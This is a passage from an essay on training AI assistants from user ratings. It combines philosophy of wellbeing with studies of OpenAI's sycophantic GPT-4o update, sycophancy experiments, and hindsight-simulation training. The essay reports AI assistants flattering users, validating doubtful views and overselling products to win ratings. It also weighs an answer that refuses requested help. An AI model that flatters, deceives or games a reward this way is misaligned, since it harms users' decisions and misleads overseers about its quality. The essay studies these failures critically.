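In 1920, before economists adopted Harsanyi's principle, Arthur Cecil Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He wanted something he could measure, and money could measure how much people desired things, so he used their desires as an indirect guide to their states of mind. Heathwood recounts that later economists dropped the idea that only states of mind matter and began to treat satisfied preferences as welfare itself.

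In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues argue that economists adopted preferences as a visible proxy for happiness, then forgot over the twentieth century that they were a proxy. A developer makes the same mistake if they start by using thumbs-ups to estimate helpfulness and end up defining helpfulness as whatever earns thumbs-ups.

Harsanyi, the economist who named preference autonomy, is a poor authority to cite for rewarding raw ratings. According to *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, he argued in 1997 that informed preferences should replace actual ones in questions about what ought to be done.

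Ordinary opinion doesn't clearly favour the preference account either. Bronsteen and colleagues asked people to read about a painter named Richard and rate, from 1 to 7, how well his life went for him. The versions varied in how happy he was, whether he had ever wanted to paint, or how successful he was. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. Surveys can't settle what wellbeing is, but a developer who adopts the preference account out of deference to users should notice that users seem to think other things matter too.

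### Wants that rest on mistakes

Most philosophers reject accounts of wellbeing based on actual preferences because of cases like the glass of acid. Heathwood (2005) argues in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that they do so too soon. He imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a river, unaware that the polluted water will make him ill.

His reply depends on adding up all of a person's desires. Each satisfied desire counts for as much as its strength, and each frustrated desire counts against by the same amount. Suppose his thirst has a strength of 6, his wish not to feel sick 8, and his wish to go hiking the next day 5. Then

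drinking = 6 − 8 − 5 = −7

going thirsty = −6 + 8 + 5 = +7.

On this theory, he should therefore stay thirsty, and this conclusion doesn't depend on what he would want if he knew about the pollution. Heathwood still maintains that quenching the thirst is good in itself. In the few minutes before the illness begins, the man is better off if he drinks. The same reasoning applies to someone who knows he needs the dentist but is too afraid of the drill to go.

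This is a good defence of actual desires, but even someone who firmly accepts it should want more than immediate thumbs-ups. Heathwood's sum covers a whole life, whereas a rating records one desire at one moment, usually before any bad effects appear, as when the man has just finished drinking and feels fine. To score an answer by this theory, a developer would have to learn which of the user's later desires the answer satisfied or frustrated, perhaps by asking her again once she knew the outcome.

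Heathwood adds that getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it when you get it. After a late night of infomercials, he might long for a vacuum-powered haircutting device but lose interest by the time it arrives. Getting it would then do him no good. If he is still pleased with it, he benefits, no matter how the advertisers produced the desire. By the same rule, an assistant that talks someone into opening a café has done her no good if she has tired of the idea by opening day. If she is still delighted, the theory counts the café as a benefit, which many people will find too generous to the assistant.

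### Wants that are not about the user's own good

Some desires are about things that never affect the person who has them. Heathwood asks the reader whether a random stranger, whom the reader will never know, should suffer from migraines. Presumably the reader prefers that the stranger doesn't. If the stranger in fact has no migraines, the simple theory implies that the reader's life has gone better, which is hard to believe.

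Some defenders respond by counting only desires about one's own life. But then a baseball fan gains nothing when his team wins the World Series, though it may be the best night of his year. Others count only a person's aims, but this excludes the fan's desire too, because he hopes his team will win but can't try to make it happen. Nobody has found a restriction that handles every case.

Raters have many preferences that are not about their own wellbeing. One may favour an answer because it is fairer to a politician she will never meet, and another because it refuses to help a stranger commit fraud. These preferences may deserve weight in training, but they are not evidence that the answer made the rater's life better. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* also warns of multiple counting. If a mother prefers answers that are good for her son, and the developer counts the son's interests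 too, those interests are counted twice.

A person can even prefer what is worse for her. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) describes two friends who both crave the last slice of pizza. One claims to be full so that the other will take it, and she is glad all evening that she did. She made a sacrifice even though she got what she most wanted.

In a harder case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves you with a powerful desire for another dose every morning, and then gives you a lifetime's supply. You now satisfy one more strong desire each day, but your life is no better. Heathwood answers that wanting something can mean either being disposed to get it or finding it appealing, and that only the second kind of wanting counts towards wellbeing. If he is right, developers have another reason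 to prefer asking users what they want over inferring it from their behaviour, because people may use an assistant compulsively without finding it appealing. A thumbs-up is still a crude way of asking, because it doesn't distinguish an answer that appealed to the user from one that she thought was fair, polite or good for somebody else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was strikingly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

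In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller account. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

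An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which is true once w exceeds one third. Below that point the ratings narrow the gap without changing the winner, so a developer could raise their weight several times before the assistant's behaviour visibly changed.

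OpenAI also had a chance to stop the release. The small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests generally looked good, though none of the tests for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers on its staff said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company sided with the users, as the argument from personal authority recommends, and later described this as the wrong call.

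The episode was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment, published no figures for how much each change contributed. It also said that in some cases the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse. A defender of stated preferences can add that users helped correct the mistake, since OpenAI was monitoring their feedback that weekend and thanked those who had spoken up. A thumbs-up after one pleasant reply and a complaint after two days of flattery are both stated preferences. The episode counts heavily against relying on quick ratings, but much less against listening to users.

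### How people rate advice that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such answers directly. They first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-4o. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping only those where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's good intentions and criticised the park.

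Three experiments then compared answers that endorsed the user's actions with answers that disapproved of them. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing answers, in points on seven-point scales.

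| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Rated quality | Trust in the model's ability | Would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.61 |

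For real conflicts, participants who received endorsing answers felt about 25% more in the right than those who received disapproving ones, and were about 10% less willing to apologize, take the initiative or change their own behaviour. They were also about 13% more likely to say they would come back to the assistant. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

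Obvious precautions didn't reduce the influence of sycophantic replies. A neutral, machine-like tone didn't significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, participants who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Many participants described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

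For someone training a reward model, the quality ratings are the most worrying result. The advantage is under one point out of seven, but training with a weak penalty magnifies small preferences. If 55% of raters choose the endorsing answer over a candid one, their reward scores differ by about 0.2. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, an assistant that starts out giving both answers equally often will end up endorsing the user about 88% of the time.

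The experiments have gaps that matter here. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments only compared telling people they were right with telling them they were wrong. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged the character the participant played to be at fault, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may well have been in the right. The researchers also measured only Americans' intentions after a single session and did not check later whether friendships survived.

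Making peace is not always good for the person who does it, so being less likely to apologize does not by itself show that participants were worse off. On an account of wellbeing based on actual desires, that depends on whether they wanted to keep the relationship. If they did, an answer that pleased them but made them less likely to apologize frustrated a stronger desire than the one it satisfied, and their ratings reflected only the satisfied desire.

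### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each one by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace her value judgments, or lead her to act against her own values. A conversation had at least moderate potential if, for example, the assistant validated a questionable belief, told the user whether she was a good person, or repeatedly told her what to do about important matters.

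Users gave all three kinds of conversation a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall baseline. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

The researchers then looked separately at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent messages that the assistant drafted and came back to say that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". Ratings were well below baseline when the user's actions or value judgments had gone wrong in this way, but stayed above baseline when the user had adopted a false belief. The method partly explains this contrast, because the classifier counted expressions of regret among its signs of harm, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The contrast is still informative, because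 users can report a harm only once they notice it, and a person with a false belief usually hasn't noticed.

A further experiment tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 3,600 test conversations with a model's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. For each, they sampled 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so a larger N means stronger pressure from the reward. If the reward model always scored disempowering answers below the others, their share would fall as N grew. In fact, selecting by its scores neither raised nor lowered that share by much.

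So the reward model did not favor what users who gave thumbs-ups seemed to like, perhaps because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness. But it didn't counteract that preference either, so if a developer added raw ratings to such a reward, little in it would offset them. This fits OpenAI's account of its own update.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in both tests. Users rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer at the crucial moment. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may be unusual. The classifier measured potential harm rather than actual harm, and it sometimes made mistakes. The best-of-N test used artificial prompts, and its grader sometimes treated two answers with the same advice differently because one had added a phrase such as "but you know best". High ratings could also reflect a settled wish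 to defer to someone else's judgment, which can be reasonable.

All of this evidence is consistent with the user having authority over her own life. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether a person sees her situation accurately and judges and acts by her own values, and they object to the ratings for the sake of the people who gave them.

### Where ratings are still good evidence

Ratings remain good evidence for the tasks that Anderson and colleagues identified, where the user can judge success immediately. If she asks for a shorter email or a warmer tone, her opinion of the result is nearly the whole standard. The risks Sharma and colleagues describe are also rarest in technical work. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, fewer than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use, had moderate or severe potential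 for such harm, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Whether to reward what a user says she prefers depends on whether she would learn something after rating the answer that would change her mind, not on the subject alone. Code can run perfectly while containing a security flaw that its owner discovers a year later, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that the code is secure. But someone who asks for help wording a condolence card can judge the wording at once.

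Ratings are least reliable when the answer judges the user or someone she is in conflict with, and when the consequences arrive late. In those cases she rates the advice before she has tried it, and she often most enjoys the answer that agrees with her. Complaints are more reliable than praise. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate complaints about personal advice without treating every thumbs-up as proof that the advice helped.

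### How the account ranks the café answers

Taken at face value, the user's stated preferences rank Answer A first, B second and C last. She asked for a letter and for agreement. Answer A gives her both, B gives only the letter, and C gives neither until she produces a budget. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that she would probably also rate A above B.

Answer C is fairly sure to rank last because it frustrates a clear request and barely delays her. The order of A and B depends on how much her wish to hear agreement counts. In Heathwood's sum, that wish is one small desire among many, and B ranks above A if its warning about either risk saves her from a larger disappointment later. But she would rate the answers before she resigned, when the agreement had already pleased her and neither risk had harmed her, so a reward model trained on ratings like hers would still score Answer A highest.

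## How to reward what users would prefer if informed

The café user would rate the three answers before she knew how the café turned out. A developer could instead try to reward the answer she would prefer if she knew. Philosophers have worked on this idea for about 150 years, mostly by finding a mistake that remained in the previous version.

### From better information to better advice

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every action open to him. This handles the glass of acid and the polluted river, because nobody who foresees the illness wants the drink. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 trace later versions of this idea in a LessWrong essay. In 1971 John Rawls added that the person should review what it would be like to carry out each plan, since someone can know every fact about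 life at sea without knowing how seasickness feels. In 1982 Harsanyi, the economist who defended preference autonomy, also asked for the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to choosing, which matters because a furious or exhausted person may have all the facts and still want something she will reject the next morning.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt came close to turning the idea into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person confronts a desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. If the desire survives, it is rational. Suppose a girl's parents punished her for playing, and as an adult she dislikes all relaxation. If the dislike would fade if she repeatedly reminded herself that nobody will punish her now, Brandt counts it as irrational. Sennett, in *Brandt's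 Search for Rational Desires*, stresses that only information may be used to change the desire. Prestige, value-laden language, rewards and induced relaxation are excluded because each could bring in somebody else's values.

Sennett also finds a serious gap in Brandt's test. An alcoholic may know that he lost his family, job and friends through drinking, and still crave a drink. Because the craving persists even though he knows the facts, the test counts it as rational. Brandt accepted this result for desires that people learn very early and can't get rid of. Developers shouldn't accept it, because a reward built on his test could favour telling the man where to buy alcohol.

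Peter Railton's 1986 version handles the alcoholic better. Railton asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want his actual self to want. An alcoholic fully informed about himself would probably want to be rid of the craving. Railton's version also allows for the two selves having different needs. In crazy88's example, someone who wants to see a film needs to look up the times, but his informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving hard theorems. A hard theorem would do the labourer no good, but the informed self, as an adviser, can recognise this and recommend something else. Philosophers call theories like Railton's ideal-advisor theories.

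In 1986, James Griffin tied wellbeing to informed desires, but he held that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. He thought information improves our desires by helping us see what is worth wanting. His view is therefore close to an objective-goods account, under which informed ratings would only be evidence of what is good for users.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on a desire theory, something benefits a person only if she actually wants it. If the café user would want a budget once informed but doesn't want one now, giving her one satisfies no desire of hers. An assistant that follows the theory strictly has to show her why a budget matters, so that she comes to want one.

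### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed the most ambitious version, as the goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all humankind. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that, under this extrapolation, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might still disagree about pizza toppings.

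Railton was defining what is good for a person, so a single clear counterexample can sink his theory. Yudkowsky was proposing a way to find out what people value, and crazy88 points out that such a method can be useful without being perfect. A reward model is in the same position. Yudkowsky also named three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong, and they apply just as well to one user and one assistant:

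- **Spread** is unpredictability. Nobody can tell which of several things she would want.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. She would complain if she got a banana and complain if she didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now.

Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should extrapolate someone's wishes only as far as that person would readily agree. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept their decision. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to superintelligence, and he denies that it would help someone to give them a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. A present-day assistant that drafts letters is much more like the friend than like a superintelligence.

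His AI also needs more certainty to act on an extrapolated wish than to heed an extrapolated warning. For example, if our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop guessing and call a programmer; an assistant can ask the user instead.

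### Five ways to approximate an informed user

No developer can produce a fully informed user, but several procedures get part of the way.

| Procedure | Main cost | Part of the ideal it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Give raters the facts | Someone must find and check the facts for each case | Knowledge of the options |
| Let raters deliberate | Fewer ratings for the same money | Careful reasoning in a calm state of mind |
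| Ask again later | Months of delay, and people who drop out | Experience of the option they chose |
| Show simulated outcomes | Building a simulator and checking it against reality | Foresight of consequences |
| Have a model play the informed user | Little per rating, but much to validate | Every part in principle, but only as a guess |

A briefing contains only what its author thought relevant, and that selection can reflect the author's values. Also, however much a hired rater studies café rents and closures, he can say only what he would do with the user's savings, not what she would do.

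Brandt's rules are a sensible protocol for deliberation. Raters should see the facts more than once, without hurry, and with no hint of which answer the company prefers. If each rating takes twenty minutes rather than two, the same budget buys a tenth as many, so it makes sense to reserve this protocol for personal advice.

The easiest way to ask again is to read the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for learning from it. Suppose an assistant gives a long explanation and the user replies that she wanted only yes or no. The researchers show the model her reply and check how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. If a word has become less likely, they treat her reply as evidence against it and train the model to use it less in similar conversations. This catches mistakes that users notice and mention within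 minutes, but in the café example the developer would have to ask a year later.

A language model can also play the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users trained to assess each reply in the first person. Small assistants trained on these assessments met more of the requirements on a standard checklist than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, and the training took much less computation. But these simulators imitate users as they are, and the checklist doesn't measure whether users' lives improved.

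A model of the fully informed user is harder to validate than a model of the actual user. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user may look reasonable and still omit what is needed to reproduce her behaviour. The researchers find such gaps by simulating a real conversation and comparing the simulation with the original. Nobody can run that check on a fully informed version of her, because that version has no real conversations to compare against.

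### How hindsight simulation removes the reward for false hopes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed method for showing people outcomes, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and an evaluator rates the assistant only after that. In training, the evaluator can also be a language model.

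The method uses the difference between two expected values. Let U(s) be how well the user will fare, given her next actions, if the world is in state s.

foresight value = average of U(s) over the states she believes in after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s) over the states the simulator considers likely

An immediate rating reflects foresight value, which is how well the user expects things to turn out. The assistant has just influenced her beliefs, so it can raise that rating by making her too optimistic. The developer can prevent the assistant from influencing the simulator directly by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant's words then affect the simulated outcome only through what the user does.

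Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the feature she needs and −1 if it doesn't, and there is a 30% chance that it does. If an honest assistant tells her this, she expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so she doesn't buy and gets 0. If a second assistant convinces her that the chance is 90%, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys the television and gives a high rating. Immediate feedback favours the overselling assistant by 0.8. A simulator that uses the 30% chance gives her purchase an average value of −0.4, so hindsight favours the honest assistant by 0.4.

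The simulator needn't be exactly right. If it estimates the chance at 45%, the purchase is worth −0.1 and the reward still favours the honest assistant. At 60%, the purchase is worth 0.2 and the reward favours the wrong assistant. The main advantage of the method is that sales talk can't raise the simulator's estimate from 45% to 60%. But training can teach an assistant to recommend whatever products the simulator overrates.

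*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in automated AI research in which one model proposed research steps and was rewarded according to another model's predictions of how well they would work. When the researchers left the predictor unchanged, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply after step 64 of training and reached about 2.0 by step 96. The gap stayed below 1 when they recalibrated the predictor on real results, and a fourth recalibration helped bring it down from 0.85 to 0.17. Developers who reward simulated outcomes should therefore expect to need real outcomes regularly to recalibrate their predictors.

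They also have to decide how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows. If each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, a 12-month simulation leaves out at most 28% of the total (0.9¹²), and a 24-month simulation at most 8%. A three-month simulation could leave out as much as 73%, so a café that does well in its first summer could look like a success even if it later fails.

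### What happened when 200 people went shopping

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a shopping assistant. The assistant had access to the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

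During training, a large language model played the customers and rated the assistant. One assistant trained on immediate ratings scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had all left without buying. When it was trained on ratings given in hindsight, it scored 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for utility. Utility was still 0.12 when the small assistant's own model replaced the large simulator.

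They then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Participants asked about the products, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| Training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret rate |
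|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 of a point, so a developer looking at those alone would have slightly preferred the assistant that left people worse off. Immediate ratings were also more informative when the assistant was more truthful. They correlated with participants' real utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but not detectably for the other one.

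The trial is strong evidence that hindsight training makes an assistant more honest about whether a product meets a known need. It is much weaker evidence about wellbeing, because the researchers told participants in advance what to require. Nobody could discover in hindsight that 8K resolution hadn't been worth wanting. Participants also chose from a few set questions, read prepared replies and didn't receive a television, in sessions that typically lasted about five minutes.

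Work from 2026 extends simulation to longer and more serious interactions. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a clinical assistant on simulated patients. The assistant's reasoning and safety improved, even in specialties it had not trained on, but the researchers say it still needs testing with real patients. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of work and home life in which actions have delayed consequences, which Liang and colleagues had left for future research. According to their own evaluator, the simulation produced more meaningful threads of events and fewer repeated actions than four simpler methods. However, a more coherent simulation may still be a bad forecast of, for example, a user's visit to a new café.

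### Whether one person can compare all her possible lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. As crazy88 reconstructs his argument, a person can judge some lives only by living them, but living one life can leave her unable to judge another without bias. To become fully informed, she would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubts that remembering a life from such a changed perspective is enough to evaluate it. He also thinks the process might drive her insane.

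Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. In his review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such a person to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require full information. They don't apply to a theory based on what someone would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing.

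The informed self's advice may also change with age. At 30 she might advise opening the café, and at 60 she might advise keeping the pension. Sobel objects that consulting all these selves yields conflicting advice, while picking a single age is arbitrary. Crazy88, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggests simulating many versions of the person and letting them vote and bargain. No version would have lived every life, and if most of the possible lives end in madness, most of a randomly selected group of voters could be mad. A commenter on the essay asks why voting should settle conflicts within one person when few people think it settles conflicts of values between people.

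These objections seriously weaken full information as a definition of wellbeing, but they matter less for a reward model, which usually has to compare answers rather than whole lives. Nobody needs to have lived as both a café owner and an employee to judge whether she should hear about two risks before resigning. A developer can ask users for their view after a week, a month and a year, and use it if it stays the same. Sobel's problem remains when the view changes, and for questions such as whether to have a child, where the choice may change what the person is able to care about.

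Yudkowsky appears to have answered Sobel in a comment under the essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but knowing this gives him no reason to start taking it. He concludes that people should judge future experiences by their present values and not automatically adopt their future selves' desires. A developer who asks users again a year later faces the same difficulty, because the advice may have changed the users who say they are satisfied.

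### How the presentation of facts changes what people want

Brandt wanted people to see the facts in an ideally vivid way. The philosopher David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can be presented in many ways, that people may want different things depending on the presentation, and that the idea of full information doesn't determine which presentation is right.

Suppose a user asks whether to open a café, and six in ten cafés like hers close within five years. A developer could give raters that figure or tell them that four in ten survive. The developer could also show them an interview with an owner who lost her house, or one with an owner who has never been happier. All of this information may be true. Raters who see the first interview will probably prefer the more cautious answer, but there is no basis for calling them better informed than raters who see the second.

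A defender of Brandt can count only the desires that a person would have under every accurate presentation. This leaves some questions unanswered, which seems better than letting the choice of film clip decide them. Developers can test whether a preference meets this standard by randomly assigning raters to different accurate presentations and comparing the results. If the ranking of the answers reverses, the ratings reflect the presentation, and developers should treat the case as having a large spread.

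### Whether the informed self is a stranger

Rosati also argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy that she lacks to understand how this feels to them. She may then care no more about what that self wants than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order.

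Rosati doubts that this is decisive. Shemmer reports that she allows the informed self's reactions can carry authority as long as they address the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu gives another reply by counting a person's ideals as part of what moves her. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her informed self's advice connects to something she already cares about.

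Shemmer thinks Railton's theory has a deeper problem, because it doesn't specify how the informed self should choose its advice. John may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that doesn't make sweeping good for the neighbour. Similarly, an informed self could want the actual self to do things that aren't good for the actual self. The natural remedy, requiring the informed self to be benevolent, would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting to promote someone's wellbeing, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

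Sobel describes an extreme case in which an informed self, accustomed to perfection, judges that the ordinary person would be better off dead than living her limited life. A commenter under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that such an adviser would more sensibly recommend raising her to its own level. Yudkowsky replies that the judgement comes from a habit of measuring everything as a loss from one's own position, which a well-constructed adviser wouldn't have.

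The circularity counts against Railton's theory as a definition, but a developer can still use the theory by taking some concern for the user as given. Shemmer also usefully requires, at minimum, that the informed self give only advice whose justification could be clear to someone the person reasonably trusts. Together with Yudkowsky's rule for friends, this gives a workable limit. The reward should use corrections the user would accept once someone explained them, and ignore wishes that only a distant version of her would have.

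### Mistakes that hindsight doesn't reveal

Asking users later corrects only the mistakes that they discover. Liang and colleagues found an example in one of their hindsight-trained assistants. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant told him that only the $950 model did, and he bought it. His utility was 770/950, or 0.81. Because the racks were adjustable, he would not have learned from the purchase that he had overpaid by $180, so he had no reason to lower his rating.

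People who decline an option have the same problem. In the trial, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, the second rating would not have exposed it. Similarly, someone who keeps her job on an assistant's advice never learns how the café she considered opening would have done. Simulation can help, because the developer can reveal what the rejected options were like. Liang and colleagues tried this under the name oracle hindsight. It works only if the simulator knows what the user doesn't. If they share a false belief, for instance that a supplement works, the user will be as satisfied with the advice in hindsight as at first.

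Luck can also make real outcomes misleading. A reckless plan sometimes succeeds, and the user will then praise the assistant that encouraged her. A developer can't tell from one follow-up whether the advice was good or the user was lucky, so the developer has to average over many similar users or simulate the same decision many times.

### What the informed café user would prefer

Answer B comes closest to what the informed user would want, because she hears about the two risks before she resigns. If she already knew about both, she loses only half a minute. The praise in Answer A adds little, because an informed user wouldn't need reassurance about a good plan or want it about a bad one.

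Whether Answer C beats Answer A depends on how many users a budget would stop. Suppose that 10 out of 100 users like her would postpone the café if they saw a budget, and that each would avoid a loss of 20 units. Suppose also that refusing to write the letter annoys each user who doesn't postpone by 1 unit. If B's question leads four of the ten to draw up a budget, B is worth 4 × 20 = 80 units more than A. If C's refusal leads six to do so, C is worth 6 × 20 − 94 = 26 units more than A. C beats A if it leads at least five of the ten to draw up a budget, and beats B if it leads at least nine.

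A reward based on average hindsight ratings could therefore favour withholding help from 95 people to protect five, if the five's losses are large enough. Yudkowsky's rule for friends would block this, because most users would readily agree to hear a question and few would agree to a refusal. The rule keeps the order at B, A, C, whereas without it C moves ahead of A whenever the simulator predicts enough ruined savings.

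## How to tell whether a correction replaces the user's values

When a developer briefs raters, asks them again after a year or simulates the outcome, the resulting scores differ from what users first said. In the café case, predicted losses could move Answer C, which withholds the letter, ahead of Answer A. The developer may then report that an informed user would want C, although no user has said so. The corrections may have brought the scores closer to what the user wants, or they may have replaced her opinion with the developer's. Philosophers use "laundering" to mean filtering or correcting preferences before counting them. Some recommend it, and others suspect that it passes off one person's values as another's.

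### Laundering as an open policy

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, recommends laundering, or leaving objectionable preferences out of the count, to rescue moral theories that judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In its simple form, such a theory gives a sadist's enjoyment of cruelty the same standing as a starving person's enjoyment of a meal. Goodin prefers laundering to the usual remedy, which is to give everyone rights that block certain results no matter how many people want them.

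To stop an assistant from helping with fraud, developers can set a rule that blocks such answers however highly raters score them, or they can delete the ratings that favour those answers from the training data. Outsiders can read a published rule and argue with it, but they can't tell from a finished reward model which ratings were deleted.

Goodin looks first for grounds within the person's own preferences. A smoker who keeps trying to quit wishes he didn't want cigarettes, so ignoring his craving respects something else he wants. A harder example, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who has considered the risks and still refuses to wear a seat belt. His plans and commitments presumably depend on staying healthy, and Goodin thinks this implicit preference can override the stated one. But while the smoker would agree to be corrected, the driver has already refused, so correcting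 him relies on someone else's interpretation of his life.

Harsanyi, who defended preference autonomy, excluded antisocial preferences on different grounds. He argued that we count other people's preferences out of sympathy for them, and that our sympathy doesn't oblige us to help sadists cause suffering, however many there are and however much they would enjoy it. He didn't claim that the sadist really wants to be kind, so anyone who disagrees can see what he excluded and why. A developer can also exclude spiteful ratings, provided they state what they excluded and why, and don't call the result the rater's informed preference.

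### The charge against preference purification

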